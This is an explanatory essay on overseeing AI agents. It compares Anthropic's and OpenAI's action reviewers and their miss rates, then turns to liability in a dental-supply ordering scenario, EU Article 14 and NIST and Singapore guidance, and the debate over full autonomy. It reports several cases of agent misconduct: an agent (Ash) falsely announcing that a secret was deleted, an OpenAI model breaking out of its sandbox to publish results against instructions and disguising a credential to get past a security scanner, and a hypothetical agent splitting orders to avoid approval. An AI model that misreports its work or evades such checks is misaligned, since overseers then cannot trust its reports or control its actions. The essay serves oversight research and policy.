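Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. It also doesn't receive tool results, which may contain prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in a web page or file). As a result, the reviewer sometimes lacks facts it needs. If the agent proposes to cancel a computing job that the user never named, the reviewer can't check whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

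Both companies have published error rates:

| Test | Reviewer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from ordinary use inside the company | OpenAI | Refused 0.9% |
| 10,000 actions from ordinary use inside the company | Anthropic | Blocked 0.4% |
| Artificial cases in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted | OpenAI | Missed 9.7% |
| 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted | Anthropic | Missed 17% |
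| Artificial cases of prompt injection | OpenAI | Missed 0.7% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out | Anthropic | Missed 5.7% |

The two reviewers faced different cases, so the table doesn't show which is better. The 17% is also uncertain, because it represents about nine misses in 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. These few cases are still more informative than invented ones, because they were real actions that staff had refused or that someone had flagged later.

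In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes, and the agent might overwrite the project's history. The request relates to the same work, but it doesn't authorise overwriting the history.

Anthropic chose to accept some missed dangerous actions to reduce false alarms. A quick first check flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second check reconsiders everything the first one flagged, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises the miss rate to 17%.

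At these rates, the reviewer would wrongly block about 12 actions an hour if it checked every step the hundred agents took. If three steps an hour were harmful, it would miss about one every two hours, or roughly 12 a day. Nobody would have to review 60 flags an hour, but the company would still need a way to find and repair the harm from the harmful steps that got through.

Anthropic considers its reviewer a substantial improvement for people who had turned off approvals, but arguably worse for those who read every request carefully. Neither company measured how many of the same cases a tired user would catch, so it is unclear how the reviewers compare with ordinary human approval.

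The reviewers also return some decisions to the user. Claude Code stops and asks the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in total, or ends the run if there is no screen to ask on. OpenAI's system also stops after repeated refusals. This limits how often an agent can retry a refused action in different forms.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that people and other AI systems have misled Auto-review into approving commands. Auto-review checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so it can miss an agent that causes harm inside the sandbox or hides the purpose of a request. Like other checks that start afresh each time, it may also miss harm spread over several runs.

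### What hides a problem

A person can interrupt or repair only what she knows about, and some designs make problems hard to see. OpenClaw drops the reply when a heartbeat finds nothing, and its web chat hides the heartbeat prompts and these replies from the conversation history. The stored transcript can still contain them, so a user could check whether last night's heartbeats ran, but she would have to think to look there.

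She can also tell OpenClaw to show every reply, but then she could get dozens of empty messages a day. A small program could instead alert her if no heartbeat had finished for two hours. It would have to run outside the gateway, because a crashed gateway can't send an alert.

An agent can also report that it has completed a task when it hasn't. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher emailed a fictional password to Ash, an agent with a different owner, then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After the researcher had rejected several partial solutions and twice approved a drastic one, Ash reset its own email program and announced that the secret was gone. But Ash's owner found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. The reset had removed only Ash's access to the mailbox, and the owner had to set up that access again.

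Anyone who read Ash's announcement would have thought that the password was safe and the work was finished. Neither was true, but a person could find that out only by looking in the mailbox. Similarly, the message "Setup Complete!" suggested that the work was finished while two background programs were still running.

Some of an agent's reports are harder to judge because they are partly true. In its dispute with the researcher whose name it had published, Ash removed the name from its memory files and told him that the record was gone. The name was still in the conversation, which the harness kept adding to Ash's context. A search of the memory files would have supported Ash's claim, so to catch the error, the owner would have had to know where else Ash got its information.

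Ash's promises in the same conversation were no more reliable. It said it was done responding, which it couldn't enforce, and spent over an hour agreeing under pressure to leave the server. Its owner reversed this with a single message saying that the server belonged to Ash, and Ash replied, "Understood. I'll stay." But nothing in the system would have prompted him to check the conversation in time.

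A harness can check an agent's reports against the environment. After the agent reports that it has deleted an email, the harness can list the mailbox and show the owner the result. It is much harder to check a report that the agent has fairly summarized forty plumbers' reviews.

### Why OpenAI paused a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how step-by-step checks fell short with a model the company had built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry, and staff had limited, monitored access to it.

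In one test, the model was told to find a faster way to train a small language model and to post the results only on Slack, the workplace chat service. The test was also a public contest whose rules told participants to submit their results on GitHub, and the model followed the contest rules instead. The sandbox should have blocked this, but after about an hour the model found a weakness in it and published its method. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

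OpenAI quickly closed the submission, removing it from consideration, but other participants had already read it and OpenAI couldn't make the method private again. Six later record-setting entries cited the submission, including one by a competitor's model.

In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. A security scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential and tried again. It wrote in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was getting around the scanner. Someone who read the whole sequence could have seen what it was doing, even though some individual steps looked acceptable.

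The same problem can occur with ordinary email. An agent that manages the woman's mail may have good reasons to open a bank statement and to write to a plumber. If it copies her account number from the statement into the message, the two actions together leak her data. A reviewer that sees only "send a reply to the plumber" may approve the message.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and made several changes before restoring limited access. It built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to keep following its instructions during long runs, when it had found that models were worse at remembering them. It also made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done. A new monitor checks the model's actions as they happen for signs that it is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the model continue.

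OpenAI tested the monitor by rerunning the model with the new safeguards in a small set of situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. One miss was a command that would have stopped every program the model was allowed to stop on its machine, but it timed out before it could run.

The account gives no numbers for the cases replayed, caught or missed, and OpenAI assessed the severity itself. The model also didn't always attempt the same action again, so some of the improvement could be due to chance. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. But it published this on the day it realised that its agents had attacked Hugging Face a week earlier, so the lack of observed problems is limited reassurance.

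The monitor still relies on a person to make the final decision, and that person may arrive late. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, considers a proposal to let agents respond first to faults in computer systems and call a person only when they can't fix one. He expects this to work in many cases, but he worries about the rare complex fault that the agents try to repair and make worse. The person then has to understand both the original problem and everything the agents have changed.

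Hochstein predicts that people may have to fight agents that are still trying to repair the system, but he gives no case in which this has happened. If it did happen, a person would first need a way to withdraw the agents' permission to change anything while keeping their logs. Otherwise, the agents could change the system again before she had worked out what was wrong.

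## Rules and responsibility for steps nobody requested

A person who learns in the morning what an agent did overnight may be able to repair some of it, but someone has to answer for the rest. Suppose a company with twelve dental clinics uses an agent to buy supplies. A consultant wrote the agent's instructions, which include "Never let a clinic run out of gloves" and "Accept equivalent substitutes". At 02:10, a wholesaler's agent emails that the usual nitrile gloves are out of stock and offers "equivalent" gloves at a discount if the company orders by 03:00. The substitutes are latex, which can cause serious allergic reactions. The email triggers the purchasing agent, which orders 60,000 gloves for €4,800, and the wholesaler ships them at 05:00. A week later, a patient with a latex allergy has a severe reaction.

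### What each party controlled

Nobody at either company requested this order, but people at both had set up systems that could make it happen.

| | What they controlled | What could have prevented the order |
|---|---|---|
| The dental company | The agent's accounts, spending limit and triggers | Software that holds every substitute until a person approves it |
| The wholesaler | Its agent's messages, the deadline and the terms of sale | Software that refuses substitutes without a person's confirmation |
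| The consultant | The wording of the instructions | "Never order latex", if the model complied |
| The model's provider | The model's training and the published information about its limits | A model that checks more reliably what "equivalent" means |

The dental company and the wholesaler could each have blocked the order regardless of the model's output, while the consultant and the provider could only have made it less likely by influencing the model. The dental company bears the most responsibility because it also chose to let a stranger's email start a run that could spend its money.

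If the wholesaler's agent had described the gloves as latex-free, most of the blame would shift to the wholesaler. If the instructions had banned latex and the model had ordered it anyway, the provider would bear more of the blame, though the company would still have relied on written instructions when it could have used a software rule. Who pays is a separate question that depends on national law and the contracts between the companies.

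It is even debatable whether the agent acted without instructions. Three US agencies offer a definition in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the agent's operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. A "control incident" is one in which significant uninstructed actions compromise the operator's policies or controls, for example through unauthorised payments. (The title refers to "super intelligence" because a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use that term for AI, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.)

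The glove order probably counts as instructed, because the operator had told the agent to accept substitutes. If the company required approval for orders above €2,000 and the agent split the purchase into three orders of €1,600 to avoid asking, that would probably be a control incident. But if hidden text in the wholesaler's email had told the agent to split the order, the agencies would count the action as instructed and wouldn't treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. Although the patient's injury is the same in both cases, the distinction helps engineers work out whether the agent exceeded its instructions or an outsider hijacked it.

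### What Article 14 requires, and when

The EU's AI Act includes a legal duty of human oversight for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. The current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Providers, the companies that put such systems on the market, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

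- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- choose not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

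None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in the fields listed in Annex III of the Act, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

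Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amended article doesn't specify whether replacing an agent's model or letting the agent rewrite its own instructions counts as a significant change.

The glove order would probably fall outside Article 14 even after these dates. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an analysis by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of the Annex III fields, and buying gloves isn't among them. The agent is also unlikely to count as a safety component of a product, because the Omnibus ties that category to the provider's intended purpose and excludes systems meant only for purposes such as automation, convenience or efficiency.

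Classifying systems by purpose is awkward for general-purpose agents because their tasks can change. If a dental nurse calls in sick at 04:00, the same agent might compare temporary workers and reject five of them. Choosing workers is an employment matter, so this use could be high-risk even though the company installed the agent to buy supplies. To stay outside the high-risk rules, a provider or deployer therefore needs to restrict what the agent can do as well as describe its purpose.

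### Whether the article fits an unattended loop

Article 14 requires that systems be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, but it doesn't require a person to approve every action. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, it also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have confirmed it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. Since the lawmakers spelled out a check before action for those systems, it is hard to read one into the general rule.

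But a stop button provides little effective oversight when nobody is awake to press it. If Article 14 did cover the purchasing agent, the company could train a manager during the day to understand the agent's limits and read its logs. At 02:10, she couldn't interpret the word "equivalent" before the agent acted on it, because the agent placed the order instead of recommending it. If an alert woke her, she could still reverse the order until 05:00. After that, she could stop the agent safely, but the gloves would still be on their way to the clinics.

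Automation bias also works differently here. The article particularly emphasizes systems that provide information or recommendations for people's decisions, where the danger is that someone accepts bad advice. The manager never saw any advice about the gloves. If she relied too much on the agent, she did so weeks earlier, when she concluded from several hundred good orders that she no longer needed to check them.

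The article fits much better if the harness distinguishes between actions. The agent could reorder the usual gloves at any hour but hold orders for substitutes until the manager arrives at 08:00. She would then have a real chance to understand the risky purchase and refuse it. The requirement that oversight suit the system's risks and autonomy seems to allow this arrangement. The same requirement gives a regulator grounds to object if a company lets an agent take dangerous, irreversible actions when nobody can respond.

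It is uncertain how strict regulators will be. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers understand a system's limits well enough. The company with the purchasing agent would pass a simple test that only checked for a stop button. A stricter test could insert harmful orders at different hours and count how many the manager stops in time.

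### What newer guidance adds

Official guidance specific to agents has mostly come from outside the EU, and it focuses on permissions and records. The US standards agency, NIST, launched a programme in February 2026 to support industry standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the resulting guidelines as voluntary. Besides safety, the programme aims to increase the use of agents and keep the US in the lead.

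One concern is that nobody may be able to tell which agent did what. Companies often run automated programs under shared accounts. If the purchasing agent used the manager's login, the wholesaler's records would show that she had bought the gloves at 02:10. A NIST concept paper from February proposed giving each agent its own identity. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes the worry that agents could otherwise become privileged users with unclear accountability.

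*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles for NIST after the concept paper drew more than 600 responses. According to Biometric Update, an agent should be traceable to whoever launched it, its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a person should become involved as the stakes rise. The agent should also leave a record it can't alter, which matters because agents can often edit their own files.

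The principles also address the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone without authority tricks a program that has it. The wholesaler has no right to spend the dental company's money, but its email can lead the purchasing agent to spend it. NIST proposes combining several controls, including a fixed rule, separate from the model, that determines what the agent may do. Such a rule could block a latex order however persuasive the email was. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles.

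Traceability would help an investigator reconstruct the order, but the person who launched an agent isn't necessarily the one to blame. An office assistant may have clicked "start" on a system whose permissions a director had approved. The record would also need to show who set the spending limit and who wrote the instructions.

Singapore's guidance addresses organisations more directly. MDDI announced it on 22 January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* summarises its four steps: assess the risks and limit agents' powers, make people accountable at critical points, apply technical controls throughout an agent's life, and train and inform its users.

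IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* says humans must remain accountable, but accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale, a tension that Article 14 leaves open. The dental company could therefore be held responsible for an order that none of its staff had seen. This is reasonable if the company chose the agent's powers, because otherwise it could reduce its responsibility by monitoring the agent less.

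An organisation's own controls also reach only so far. Reid and colleagues sort systems into three tiers by the rules that the interacting agents are certain to share:

| Tier | The purchasing agent's situation | Who can set rules |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | It deals only with the company's own stock-keeping agent | The dental company |
| Federated governance | It buys in a marketplace whose members have agreed on rules | The members together, or whoever runs the marketplace |
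| Open environment | It answers emails from any supplier's agent on the internet | No single authority |

In a marketplace, the members could require every listing to state what a glove is made of, and could give buyers until morning to cancel. In the open environment, the dental company can only protect itself, for example by ignoring unknown senders. It can't make other suppliers' agents describe their goods properly. Reid and colleagues identify who could act on each risk and describe where no existing organisation can. They make no policy recommendations, and they leave out cases in which people deliberately break the agreed rules, such as a wholesaler lying about the gloves.

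### The argument against full autonomy

All of this guidance assumes that organisations will use agents and should control them better. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that developers should stop short of one kind altogether. The four authors worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into the following year. Their argument starts from a scale of how much of a program the model controls, applied here to the purchasing agent:

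| Level | What the model could do for the clinics |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Write a summary of the stock, which doesn't affect what the program does next |
| Router | Choose between "reorder" and "wait" |
| Tool call | Choose an ordering function and fill in the product and quantity |
| Multi-step agent | Choose which functions to use, in what order, and whether to continue |
| Fully autonomous agent | Write new programs and run them |

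People give up more control at each level of autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues examined how this affects fourteen values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. A more autonomous agent can take on more tasks and may save more time. But it also increases risks to privacy, safety and security, because it can reach more data and combine harmless actions into a harmful sequence. One error can also cause others, and finding and fixing them may use up the time the agent saved.

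At the top level, developers no longer determine which code the agent can run. At the lower levels, they can block certain functions, such as communication with outsiders, but an agent that writes its own code may get around the block or override human control altogether. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit from full autonomy that would justify this risk, and recommend agents that leave people some control.

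In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The case supports having people check a warning against independent information. It offers less support for routine approvals, in which a person often sees only what the agent put in the request.

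Mitchell and colleagues don't define full autonomy by whether anyone is present. A purchasing agent limited to fixed ordering functions counts as a multi-step agent even if it runs alone all night, and a programming agent that writes and runs code may reach the top level of their scale even if its user watches every line. They also define full autonomy in two ways. Their scale refers to creating and running new code, which would include many ordinary programming agents. Elsewhere they add "beyond predefined constraints", which might exempt an agent confined to a secure sandbox. The ban they propose is therefore either sweeping or fairly narrow, depending on the definition.

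The paper's evidence comes from research papers, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports. It shows many ways autonomy could cause harm, but doesn't measure how much harm each level of autonomy causes. The claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit is also hard to reconcile with the paper's discussion of the environment, which suggests that more autonomous agents may find solutions people hadn't foreseen.

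Mitchell and colleagues consider the view that fully autonomous systems could help explain human intelligence or compensate for human error, and that artificial general intelligence could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. They reply that even such a system should remain under some human control. They also reported in early 2025 that technology companies had held off releasing agents that buy things on their own, because an agent with access to a bank account could empty it. A year later, NIST listed shopping among the emerging uses of agents in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*.

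### The case for letting agents work alone

The case for letting agents run unattended is mostly practical. If a clinic's vaccine fridge fails at 02:10, an agent that immediately orders a replacement part may save the contents. Most small companies couldn't justify paying someone to stay awake for such events. Human approval may also add little protection if nobody reads the requests carefully.

Speed is a weaker argument in the case of the gloves. The clinics didn't need them at three in the morning. The wholesaler's agent had set the deadline, which mattered only because buyers' agents could respond at that hour. If every buyer held such offers until morning, the wholesaler would have little reason to make them expire at night. Part of a fast agent's value comes from competing with other fast agents, and that part disappears if they all slow down.

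The weakness of routine approval is a good reason to ask people less often, but not to remove their control. Requiring approval for an order is worthwhile when

p × c × L > r + d

Here p is the chance that the order is harmful, c is the share of harmful orders the reviewer catches, L is the average loss from a harmful order, r is the cost of the review, and d is the cost of waiting for it. Suppose one order in a thousand is harmful, with an average loss of €20,000, while a review costs €2 and waiting costs €3. Reviewing every order is then worthwhile only if the reviewer catches more than a quarter of the harmful ones, and a tired manager might catch fewer.

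If substitutes make up 2% of orders but half of the harmful ones, one substitute in forty is harmful. Reviewing only the substitutes is then worthwhile if the manager catches more than 1% of the harmful ones. She will probably also catch more of them than before, because she has far fewer requests to read. For the fridge, waiting for approval could cost thousands of euros, so a spending limit makes more sense.

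A company can estimate the quantities in this formula. It can measure c with test orders, and d by comparing delayed orders with immediate ones. Researchers could also test whether risk rises with autonomy by giving the same agent the same tasks at different levels of control and recording the harm, ideally in a simulated environment. They would have to include rare, severe failures, which short tests are likely to miss.

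Measurement cannot settle how to count a loss that falls on somebody else. If L includes only the dental company's costs, the company may rationally accept a risk that its patients would refuse. Testing also cannot settle whether people should keep the final say over an agent that makes fewer mistakes than they do. Mitchell and colleagues think people should, but someone who cares only about the number of injuries might disagree, even with the same data.
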